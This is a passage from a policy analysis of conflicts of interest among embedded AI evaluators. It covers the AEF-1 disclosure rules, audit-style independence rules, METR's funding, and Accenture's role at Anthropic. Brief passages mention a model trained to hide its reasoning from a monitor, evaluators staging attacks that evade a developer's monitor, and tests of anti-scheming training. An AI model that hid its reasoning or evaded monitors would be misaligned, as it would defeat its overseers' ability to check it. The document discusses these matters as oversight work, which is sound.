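AEF-1 does not rule out payment by the developer. In its account of how it meets the standard, SecureBio says it asks some for-profit firms to cover the costs of an assessment and discloses this. It says it never accepts funding that depends on the results, and that it chooses its own methods and controls its own analysis.

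Section 2.4 deals with other ties mainly through disclosure. Its general condition is that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Bak-Coleman quotes or describes several of its more specific items. Under section 2.4(3), an evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, apparently with no minimum size. Section 2.4(5) requires the evaluator to state whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. The standard also addresses shares held directly by a spouse or dependant.

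Whether employment must be listed depends on when the evaluator held the job. A researcher who works part-time for OpenAI while assessing it must be listed under section 2.4(5), but one who left OpenAI last month need not be. The general condition may still apply to the former employee.

### Comparison with audit and European rules

American audit rules are tougher on money and family. Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sets out when an accountant counts as independent of a client. The general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the accountant capable of impartial judgement. The rule also lists ties that automatically disqualify. If a member of the audit team, or that person's spouse or dependant, directly owns any shares in the client, the firm is not independent, even if the shares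 are disclosed.

For jobs, Rule 2-01 is based on what the relative or former employee does or did. An auditor's sister can work in the client's canteen but not as its finance director. Someone who moved from the client to the audit firm cannot help audit any period when they worked for the client. This is often better than a fixed number of years, because it depends on whether people would be checking work their employer did while they were there. An AI evaluator could apply it by barring a developer's former staff from assessing any model or safeguard that the developer worked on while they were there.

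Rule 3526 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American auditors, requires an audit firm to describe in writing every relationship that could reasonably bear on its independence. The firm must do this before taking on a client and at least once a year afterward. It must give the description to the audit committee of the client's board, which represents shareholders, and discuss the possible effects with the committee. Shareholders don't normally see the description. AEF-1 is better in this respect because evaluators publish their answers. But AI evaluation has no equivalent of the audit committee, which is informed and has the authority to turn the firm down.

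The European Union's AI Act takes a third approach. It allows the European Commission to appoint experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind chatbots. Articles 68 and 92 require these experts to be independent of *any* provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not only the one they are evaluating. The Commission can pick evaluators from its scientific panel, whose members must also publicly declare their interests. Evaluators may get extensive access. Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a draft of the detailed rules that would let the Commission demand model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and every level of access that a provider gives its own employees.

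Taken literally, "independent of any provider" could exclude many people, since thousands of companies and universities provide some AI system. The hard part will be deciding which ties end independence. The European Commission's AI Office has begun to work on this with a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

| | Owning shares in the company assessed | Past employment there | Who sees the list |
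|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Disclose | No specific question | The public |
| US audit rules | Forbidden for the audit team, spouses and dependants | Cannot audit the period worked there | The client's audit committee |
| EU AI Act | Must be independent of any provider | Depends on how the Commission applies independence | The public, for panel members |

A public register would let readers compare an evaluator's declarations over time and across assignments. One model is American medicine, where drug and device makers must report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes them in a searchable database called Open Payments. Because the companies report the payments, they are disclosed even if a doctor fails to mention them.

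In AI, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators. That body would be well placed to keep a register of ties. Developers could file their payments, free access and job offers to evaluators' staff, evaluators could file their own lists, and the body could ask about any differences. Job offers would need some privacy, perhaps by naming only the organisation until the report is out, because few people would want their current employer to see them.

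### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 comes from Bak-Coleman, who calls its rules on conflicts of interest "Swiss cheese". One of his objections is that the Forum ignored the large literature on conflicts of interest. He counts 39 references, nearly all specific to AI and about a third of them to work from the Forum's own circle.

Bak-Coleman gives the example of an invented family. Andy and his sister found an AI developer, and their father invests in it. Andy gives his sister his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from his father's charity. While he is evaluating his former company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the old ones. Andy writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these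 conflicts.

The general condition in section 2.4 of AEF-1 covers "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and an honest reading of it would require Andy to disclose nearly everything in the story. But AEF-1 lets evaluators decide for themselves which of these ties are relevant, which is a serious weakness.

**Recent employment.** The employment question covers only people who "simultaneously" work for the developer, so Bak-Coleman is right about the text. His example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't list his job at OpenAI. The general condition evidently didn't lead METR to list it, or METR judged the job irrelevant.

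The employment question doesn't cover **past consulting** either. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor in GPT-4o's system card (the safety document published with a model). He later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating how models, including GPT-4o, behave in mental health conversations. This may be a weak case of self-review, because persuasion and mental health are different subjects, but readers can only judge that if they know about the consulting.

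In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in its own section of disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. The example shows that the checklist is a poor guide to an evaluator's ties and that a conscientious evaluator can disclose more than the checklist requires. Disclosure may not have been enough, though, because someone negotiating for a job at Anthropic arguably shouldn't have been assessing the company at all.

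**Family.** AEF-1 addresses direct shareholdings of spouses and dependants, but its checklist does not cover shares given to a sister. American audit rules would also let most siblings own some shares. A spouse's job at the developer matters more in practice. This is probably common in a small field where many people live in the same few cities, and the question about evaluation staff who work for the developer does not cover it. METR's disclosure of personal relationships to readers shows that the general condition or an evaluator's own policy can lead evaluators to disclose such ties.

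Section 2.2 bars control by the developer under assessment but not by a competitor, so it would not stop Anthropic from controlling an evaluator that assessed OpenAI. Bak-Coleman gives the real example of Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an assessor and in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't state whether Anthropic has any control. The Forum's later open letter would rule out embedded evaluators owned or governed by any frontier AI company.

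**Donors' stakes.** An evaluator may take no money from developers but depend on a donor who owns shares in them. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 allows such stakes to stay undisclosed. The ban on control by the developer does not cover a donor who only invests in it. The general condition could, but only if the evaluator knows what its donors own and thinks it relevant, so staff who never ask can truthfully say that they know of no conflict.

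Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access to pressure evaluators. He is right, but every evaluator that hopes to get access again faces this pressure, so listing it as a tie would only add the same entry to every report.

There is little so far on the Forum's side of the argument. After Bak-Coleman's first article, some people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1, and he wrote the second article in response. The open letter concedes that "far more work will be necessary", and some members do more than the checklist requires. SecureBio, for example, says it discloses potential conflicts besides funding under a separate policy. A few added questions about past jobs and consulting, offers and talks, relatives' jobs, and large donors' holdings would close most of the gaps.

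### METR as a disputed case

Arguments about independence often focus on METR, because Amodei proposed it for a central role in outside oversight. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. It also says that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that some of its main funders are linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety.

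In his first article, Bak-Coleman describes a broader pattern involving METR and the other members of the Forum, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities start evaluation organisations, and staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity had a name like "Carboniferous Giving", and the evaluator were called "Cleaner Futures". Most people would be suspicious, and their reaction is a fair test of whether an evaluator appears independent, but it cannot show whether any METR finding was wrong.

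METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them. The supporters it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and several individuals. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This policy covers executives, and it should stop employees from giving through a fund that someone else administers.

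The first statement covers the past but only mentions companies, while the second covers individual employees but only describes the present rule. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, by METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, describes an earlier, looser policy under which METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these gifts below half of its funding. She candidly gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. METR may therefore have received employees' money before the rule changed, and both of its current statements could still be true. It could clear this up by publishing the date of the change and the total it received under the old policy.

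Outsiders can check some of this. METR publishes a list of donors, and many of its staff have public career histories. Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before she took charge of the project that became METR, which began inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. American charities file public tax returns, but these generally leave out donors' names, so outsiders can't use them to confirm that no employee has given. Small gifts are hard even for METR to trace, because it recommends that most donors give through the website every.org, which passes donations on in batches.

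Sacks's point about investors is harder to dismiss, because METR's rule covers employees of frontier companies but not their shareholders. METR lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Most of that fund's money has come from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. This supports the claim that METR has a financial link to an Anthropic investor, but it doesn't show that Tallinn has tried to influence METR. He has also spent years funding work on the dangers of AI, including work that creates difficulties for developers. METR could answer much of the criticism by stating what share of its income comes from people with large holdings in the companies it assesses.

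The free tokens also need a dollar value. They are a significant benefit if METR would otherwise spend a tenth of its budget on them, but if they are worth only 1%, the access matters much more than the money. METR could quickly add up their value at list prices.

Bias is hard to spot from a finding alone. In the November assessment of Anthropic, for example, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Rapid progress might worry regulators and please investors, so it isn't clear whether an evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic would have overstated or understated the pace.

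On this evidence, METR is financially independent of developers but not of the people and funders around them. That seems independent enough for it to assess Anthropic with its ties fully disclosed. It does not justify making METR the only evaluator, particularly as many of the alternatives drew their staff and money from the same sources.

### Would stricter rules leave too few evaluators?

Strict disqualification rules could exclude many evaluators, because the field is small and most of its experience comes from dealing with developers. Defenders of lenient rules usually argue that strict ones would leave nobody to do the work, but how many evaluators a rule excludes depends a great deal on how it is written.

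Suppose the world has 100 people who can do embedded evaluations, and 60 of them once worked for one of five developers, 12 for each. Half of those 60 left more than four years ago. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the wording matters:

| Who cannot assess a given developer | People left to assess it |
|---|---|
| Anyone who has ever worked for any of the five | 40 |
| Anyone who worked for any of the five in the past four years | 70 |
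| Anyone who has ever worked for that developer | 88 |
| Anyone who worked for that developer in the past four years | 94 |

The small-pool argument is a strong objection to the first rule but a weak one to the last two. Actual losses would be larger because some people have worked for several developers, and the people lost would mainly be those who know a developer's systems best. The team could still use some of their knowledge if they were allowed to brief it but not to decide the findings.

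The second row shows why ties to competitors are difficult to judge. There is a case for counting them, because a former OpenAI employee who assesses Anthropic might favour their old employer by being harsh. But counting every past job at a competitor excludes five times as many people as counting only jobs at the developer under review. A reasonable compromise is to disclose past jobs at competitors and disqualify only for current ties, such as shares or a job offer, since someone who sold their OpenAI shares years ago doesn't gain when Anthropic gets a bad report.

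Rules about donors could do more damage, because they disqualify whole organisations at once. Almost any large foundation with an endowment owns some Microsoft, Alphabet or Nvidia shares through ordinary funds. A rule against donors having any such holdings might disqualify most nonprofit evaluators for little benefit. It would be better to ask about large, direct stakes in the developer or its competitors, much as the SEC treats direct investments more strictly than indirect ones. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. This would make evaluators less reliant on wealthy donors but dependent on the industry as a whole.

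A small hiring pool does not justify incomplete disclosure either. An evaluator can list its staff's past jobs without losing anyone, except perhaps a few people who would rather leave than disclose them. If the field is too small to exclude people with ties, readers have more need to know what those ties are.

### A worked example with five evaluators

Imagine that a nonprofit is about to send five researchers to a developer for three months to assess how it monitors its AI agents. Their answers to the questionnaire are:

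- Ana left the developer five years ago and still has vested shares in it, meaning shares that are fully hers, worth about $300,000.
- Ben's wife works in the developer's sales department and receives shares as part of her pay.
- Carla has a written job offer from the developer and hasn't replied.
- David spent a month advising the developer six years ago on a product it has since withdrawn.
- Esther has no ties to any developer.

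The stricter rule is adapted from auditing and academic publishing. Nobody may take part if they, their spouse or a dependant owns shares in the developer or a direct competitor. Anyone discussing a job with either must report it and leave the team until the talks end. Paid work for the developer disqualifies an evaluator for four years, or permanently if it involved the system under review. A close relative's job disqualifies an evaluator only if the relative's own work is under review.

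| Person | Under AEF-1 | Under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Stays; the evaluator discloses her shares | Leaves unless she sells |
| Ben | Stays; the evaluator discloses his wife's shares and should disclose her job | Leaves because of the shares |
| Carla | Stays; "No" to simultaneous employment, but the general condition should bring out the offer | Leaves until the talks end |
| David | Stays; no specific question covers his consulting | Stays; the evaluator discloses the consulting |
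| Esther | Stays | Stays |

AEF-1 leaves all five people on the team, and the stricter rule leaves two. Two people could still do a smaller review, since METR sent only one person to its pilot at Anthropic. Carla can come back if she turns the job down, although a colleague should check any work she did while considering it. Ana can come back if she sells her shares, which may be impossible while the developer is a private company.

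Ben is in the worst position. His wife works in the developer's sales department, which isn't under review, so he could stay if she only drew a salary. But she also owns shares in the developer, so he can't assess it. He can't assess its competitors either, because a bad report on one of them might raise the value of her shares. The rule keeps him out of frontier evaluation until she sells, even though he didn't choose her employer.

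If two people were too few, the nonprofit could let Ana and Ben brief the others and build testing tools, with no say in the findings. It should be least willing to compromise over Carla, because she stands to gain a job from the people she is assessing. Ana's shares are a small part of a large company, and one report may hardly change their value. The nonprofit can remove Carla's conflict by asking her to choose between the offer and the assignment.

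## Separating assignments, information and commercial work

Once an evaluator has decided who can join a team, it has to keep that team's work apart from everything else it does. It can bar staff from working inside two developers at once, keep what one team learns from colleagues on other assignments, and refuse other significant dealings with any developer it assesses.

Only separating commercial work removes a reason for the evaluator to please the developer. Separating staff assignments and information mainly protects the developer's secrets, though both also affect the evaluator's independence, either strengthening or weakening it.

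| Separation | Threats it can reduce | Threats it can increase |
|---|---|---|
| People | Familiarity, if friendships at one developer would colour a judgement of its rival | Familiarity with the one developer they see every day; self-interest, if the evaluator comes to depend on that developer |
| Information | Intimidation, because the developer has less excuse to accuse the evaluator of leaks | Intimidation, if the developer uses the controls to watch the evaluator |
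| Business | Self-interest and advocacy | None directly, though an evaluator with less income may lean harder on its donors |

### Barring simultaneous work at a rival

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about embedded evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. One of its unnamed sources described two measures under discussion. One would prevent an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The other would have the developer's employees observe the embedded team as it works. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes related protocols, including a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

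Both measures are meant to protect trade secrets, and the worry is reasonable because an evaluator that holds confidential material from several developers is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A ban on simultaneous work would not have prevented either incident.

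Such a ban can still help independence, mostly by improving access. Anthropic withholds the architecture (internal design) of its models from the METR team now working in its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears leaks because these evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Evaluators who had agreed to work nowhere else during the assignment would have a stronger case for seeing those details. The ban would also remove a temptation, since a researcher working at two rivals could win favour at one by revealing the other's work.

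A ban on working for other clients does harm when it covers a whole organisation, because an evaluator with a single client has no other client to turn to if that one objects to a finding. Having several clients may not make an evaluator much more independent, however. It would be better to apply the ban only to named individuals for the length of one assignment, so that their employer can send other people to other clients, though this takes more staff.

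Observation by the developer's employees is harder to defend. An engineer who thinks the monitoring is weak is less likely to say so with a colleague from another department in the room. The observer also learns which incidents the evaluators are looking into, which gives the developer time to prepare an explanation. In its open letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum said evaluators should have "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". In October, METR likewise proposed that developers allow private interviews.

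OpenAI's terms for its November assessments fall in between. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance to speak to Apollo Research. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

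A rule like this may discourage the most useful informants, because employees with something awkward to report have to tell the company they want to report it. thezvi adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Other employees will have noticed the dismissals, whether or not they were justified.

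When an evaluator runs attacks against live systems, an engineer should be there as an observer to stop any accident. The agreement could therefore allow observers when evaluators handle systems but exclude them from interviews and the team's own discussions.

### How an information barrier works

An information barrier stops knowledge from one assignment reaching people on another. It must cover conversations as well as files. It works best if both sides agree on the details before the evaluators arrive.

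Six METR employees are working inside Anthropic, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six employees' work. METR (2026) describes similar divisions in its ordinary evaluations, for which it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and nobody else at METR can see the model's answers. The researchers refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who knows what it is.

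**Devices.** The developer supplies the laptops so that its files stay on machines it manages. Anthropic has given the METR team company hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Using the developer's machines protects its secrets well, but a company can usually read whatever people type on its machines. Evaluators therefore need to discuss and draft their findings elsewhere, such as on their own employer's computers, with a rule against copying the developer's files onto them.

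**Notes.** Evaluators need to take some notes out of the building to write their report. The agreement should list what has to stay behind, such as source code, customer data and architecture details, and let everything else leave. Somebody may need to check the notes against that list. If the developer provides the checker, that person should come from its security or legal staff, finish within a day or two, and pass nothing to the people whose work is under review. Otherwise the developer can read the findings while the evaluators are still forming them.

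**Access logs** record who opened which file and when. METR also sends logs from most of its own platforms to software that looks for unauthorised access. Logs deter leaks and can also protect an evaluator. If one of Anthropic's methods turned up at OpenAI, the log could show that nobody from METR had opened the relevant file. But a log also reveals what the evaluators suspect, so the developer should be able to open it only when it has a specific reason to think something has leaked, and should tell the evaluator whenever it opens the log.

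**A named person to settle disputes.** Reuters' sources pointed out that the information an evaluator needs to judge risk can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a developer's training method teaches its model to hide its reasoning from the monitor. The method is a trade secret, and its ability to defeat the monitor is the most important finding in the review. The manager responsible for the model shouldn't decide what the evaluator can see or take away, and the developer is unlikely to let the evaluator decide. The agreement could name a third person whom both trust, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, and give them a few days to decide each case. OpenAI's protocols include a process for oversight and dispute resolution. Such a process is much weaker if the final decision belongs to a more senior employee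 of the developer.

Most leaks through conversation are probably accidental, so evaluators also need practice. METR trains each new employee individually by having a colleague ask awkward questions to which they must respond. It also keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry displayed on the screen outside a meeting room, and betting on public prediction markets on topics where staff may have inside information. Even confirming that METR has no access to a model can reveal sensitive information.

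METR's account is unusually detailed, but it is self-reported. The nonprofit has a SOC 2 Type I security certificate, for which an auditor examines the design of an organisation's controls at one point in time. A Type II certificate would show whether the controls worked over several months. No certificate can fix the two weakest points in any barrier between teams, because people remember what they have seen and somebody has to oversee both sides. A METR executive who approves the reports on both Anthropic and OpenAI knows what both teams found. This is hard to avoid in a small organisation, so the agreement should name the people who oversee both sides and bar them from doing embedded work.

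### What evaluators lose when they cannot compare

A strict barrier between teams makes it harder to tell whether a result is good or bad. Suppose an evaluator stages 100 attacks on a developer's monitor and the monitor catches 70. If a second team from the same organisation has just run the same attacks on a rival's monitor and it caught 95, the first result is alarming, because the developer could evidently do better. But if the barrier works, neither team knows what the other found.

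Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff may say that METR found one company's model to be better at general autonomous tasks than another's. METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model close to performing a certain task, except in official communications. This restriction is sound, because such a remark could reveal what METR had seen in an unreleased model, but it means that the people best placed to assess the whole industry have to be careful when discussing it.

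Barriers can also leave other developers exposed to a flaw that the evaluator already knows about. If METR's team at Anthropic finds a way to evade a monitor, the same method may work at OpenAI. Keeping the method secret to protect Anthropic would then leave OpenAI at risk.

Sharing methods across the barrier, but not findings, would solve part of this problem. METR already does something similar by making its own methods, tasks and infrastructure more widely available within the organisation than its results on unreleased models. But methods and findings are hard to separate completely. An attack that a researcher has improved over three weeks at Anthropic contains much of what they learned about Anthropic's monitor. A fair compromise would be to give the first developer a fixed time to repair the flaw, then let the evaluator use the general form of the attack anywhere.

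To make results comparable, developers could agree in advance on a few measures that the evaluator may collect from all of them. A small group above the barrier would compile the figures. The best precedent is the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR says its agreements with the four developers did not give them the right to approve the industry-wide publication. A developer that came out badly therefore could not block the comparison.

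Comparing assessors' conclusions also helps when they all work with a single developer. The Forum's letter calls on developers to embed several organisations and to let them share how their conclusions differ. OpenAI has four assessors, but Mother Jones notes that they work under different terms, with very different amounts of time and access. Apollo Research's team has four months, while Transluce's has six weeks. If Apollo finds a problem that Transluce missed, the most likely explanation may be that Apollo had more time.

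### Accenture and Faculty at Anthropic

Separating business is simpler in principle than separating information, but it rules out some willing and well-staffed evaluators. Accenture is the main example.

In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group. TechInformed reports that the group would train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, including engineers who install it in clients' systems, and that Accenture would make the coding tool Claude Code available to tens of thousands of its developers. The two companies were also launching a joint product, which Anthropic described as a way to help chief information officers put Claude Code at the centre of software development. Accenture thus became a large customer of Anthropic, a seller of its products and a partner in a new one.

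Accenture then moved into evaluation by agreeing to buy Faculty, a British AI company with about 400 staff. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported the agreement in January. Faculty had already worked on AI safety with both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). Under the deal, Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, was to become Accenture's chief technology officer. Reuters still described him as Faculty's chief executive in October. If he holds both posts, the person in charge of examining Claude is also a senior executive of a firm that sells it.

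Anthropic announced its evaluation partnership with Accenture on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's pledge. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Faculty will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. This investment is not a fee from Anthropic to Accenture, though Anthropic does pay Accenture directly for its work. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

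ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture "will work with other AI developers in similar capacities". This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic for evaluation work, but it creates a new conflict of interest. If Accenture examined OpenAI while selling Claude, a harsh report on OpenAI could help it sell Claude.

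By mid-October the arrangement was still at an early stage. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio. Reuters reported that Anthropic was developing three tiers of access. METR was in the highest, with access close to an employee's, and SecureBio was in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic said its partners other than METR had more limited access and publication rights for now, which presumably applies to Accenture too.

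### The Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the day Anthropic announced the partnership. It had more than 100 signatories at first, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and more than 200 by October. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* set the joint business group against the letter's condition on commercial ties. The rest of the arrangement compares with the letter as follows:

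| Condition in the letter | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator | Appears to meet it |
| The evaluator has no other significant commercial business with the developer | Fails |
| No payment or reward depends on the findings | No public sign of any |
| Funding gives evaluators confidence that they will keep it after an unflattering report | Doubtful, because Anthropic pays directly |
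| The developer embeds several organisations with different expertise | Anthropic is also working with METR and SecureBio |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Anthropic promised something close in September; still limited in October |

The failure on commercial business is clear. The letter doesn't define "significant", but a joint business group with 30,000 trained staff would count under any sensible definition. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is Anthropic's largest Claude Code deployment.

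Under Anthropic's own, looser test, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture passes depends on whether one looks at the whole company or only at Faculty. If Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Faculty in equal amounts of $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. It would also be $500,000 a year for each of the 400 or so people who worked at Faculty when Accenture agreed to buy it. Accenture could easily survive losing that money, but many of the people doing the evaluating might lose their jobs.

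Accenture's commercial work with Claude may be a larger problem than the money for evaluation. Accenture has recommended Claude to its clients and trained its staff to install it. A finding that Claude was unsafe would embarrass Accenture with those clients and reduce the value of what its staff have learned. This advocacy threat would remain even if a government fund paid for all of Faculty's work.

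Warner told Reuters that evaluators have to be independent and transparent, because their reports are no use to people who can't trust them. Anthropic has said that embedded evaluation is new, that nobody has set standards for access or reporting, and that many details are still being worked out. It argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will be useful in testing its models. None of these points, though fair, addresses the objection about joint sales.

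The field has too few evaluators, and a firm of Accenture's size can train and pay hundreds more. This is a better defence of Accenture than either company has offered. The letter's supporters also have a stake in the outcome. They include leaders of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, signing in a personal capacity, and a ban on other commercial business would keep large consulting firms out of the market their own organisations work in. This doesn't make the condition wrong, but it is a reason to judge it on its merits.

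Accenture could reduce the conflict and still do evaluations. It could appoint a head of Faculty who has no role in the rest of the firm, keep evaluators' pay independent of anything Anthropic buys or sells, and put an information barrier between the evaluators and the Claude business. These steps would help, but Accenture's top management would still oversee both groups and gain from both. Until the joint business ends, Faculty is better suited to narrow technical tests that another evaluator can repeat than to a general verdict on whether Anthropic is safe. It could give general verdicts on developers that aren't Anthropic's rivals and whose products Accenture doesn't sell, but few or no frontier developers meet both conditions.

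### The American ban on consulting for audit clients

Auditing had the same problem on a larger scale. By the late 1990s, the big American accounting firms earned a great deal from consulting for the companies they audited. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Many people concluded that Andersen had been reluctant to upset such a valuable client, although the audit fee alone would have given it a strong reason to be reluctant.

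Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which bans auditors from selling certain services to companies they audit. These include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations and running the internal audit. Auditors can still sell these services to other companies, and they can give an audit client tax advice if its audit committee approves in advance. The ban is aimed partly at self-interest and partly at self-review, such as an auditor having to judge an accounting system it designed.

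Studies of whether these services damaged audits have had mixed results. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies which paid their auditors relatively more for other services showed more signs of manipulating their profits. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) found that this result depended heavily on how one measured manipulation.

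Other studies used outcomes that are easier to observe. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that auditors with large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a struggling company might not survive. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar ones that didn't. They found no significant link between corrections and fees for two of the services that Congress banned, financial systems design and internal audit. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor came to know the business better. Corrections were more common among companies that paid their auditor more for unspecified other services.

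These studies mostly used data from before the ban, so they test the reasoning behind it more than its effect. The effect is hard to isolate because the same Act created a new regulator for auditors and made executives personally certify their companies' accounts. Companies also choose how much consulting to buy, and those that buy a lot may differ in other ways.

The evidence on appearance is somewhat clearer. *Does the Provision of Nonaudit Services Affect Investor Perceptions of Auditor Independence?* (Krishnan, Sami and Zhang, 2005) found that share prices responded less to surprises in reported profits when the auditor earned more from other services. Investors seem to have trusted those profits less. An embedded evaluator's report is of little use unless outsiders believe it, so the risk of losing their trust would be a good reason for a similar ban in AI even if the evaluators' judgement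 were unaffected.

The American audit rule on business relationships fits Accenture better than the ban on consulting does, because Accenture sells things with Anthropic more than it sells advice to Anthropic. Rule 2-01 forbids an auditor from having a direct business relationship with an audit client, except as an ordinary customer or a provider of professional services. In 2004, an SEC judge barred the accounting firm Ernst & Young from taking on new publicly traded audit clients for six months. While auditing the software company PeopleSoft, the firm had been in business with PeopleSoft to develop and market software, and its consultants were installing PeopleSoft's products for other companies. Accenture's joint product and its Claude practice look very similar to these arrangements. The rule might allow Accenture's own developers to use Claude Code if Accenture pays an ordinary price.

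The consulting ban fits Goodfire's work at OpenAI better. Goodfire will use its tools to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, and thezvi reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. He thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well be valuable, but if Goodfire helps fix a model and then reports on its safety, it will be reviewing its own work. Apollo Research has a milder version of the problem. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the new assessment builds on earlier joint work with OpenAI, which included stress-testing training methods meant to prevent scheming (a model secretly working against its developer). Testing those methods is much closer to evaluation than designing them would have been.

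A rule for AI evaluators could borrow from both parts of the audit regime. Under it, an evaluator could buy a developer's products at the normal price and charge for the evaluation itself, but could not make joint products with the developer, take commissions, resell the developer's products or give paid advice on any system it is going to assess. Free access to models for testing would need an exception, since few evaluators could do the work without it. Accenture would have to choose between selling Claude and evaluating it, and Goodfire could keep improving OpenAI's models if someone else evaluated the results.

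## Rotation and cooling-off periods

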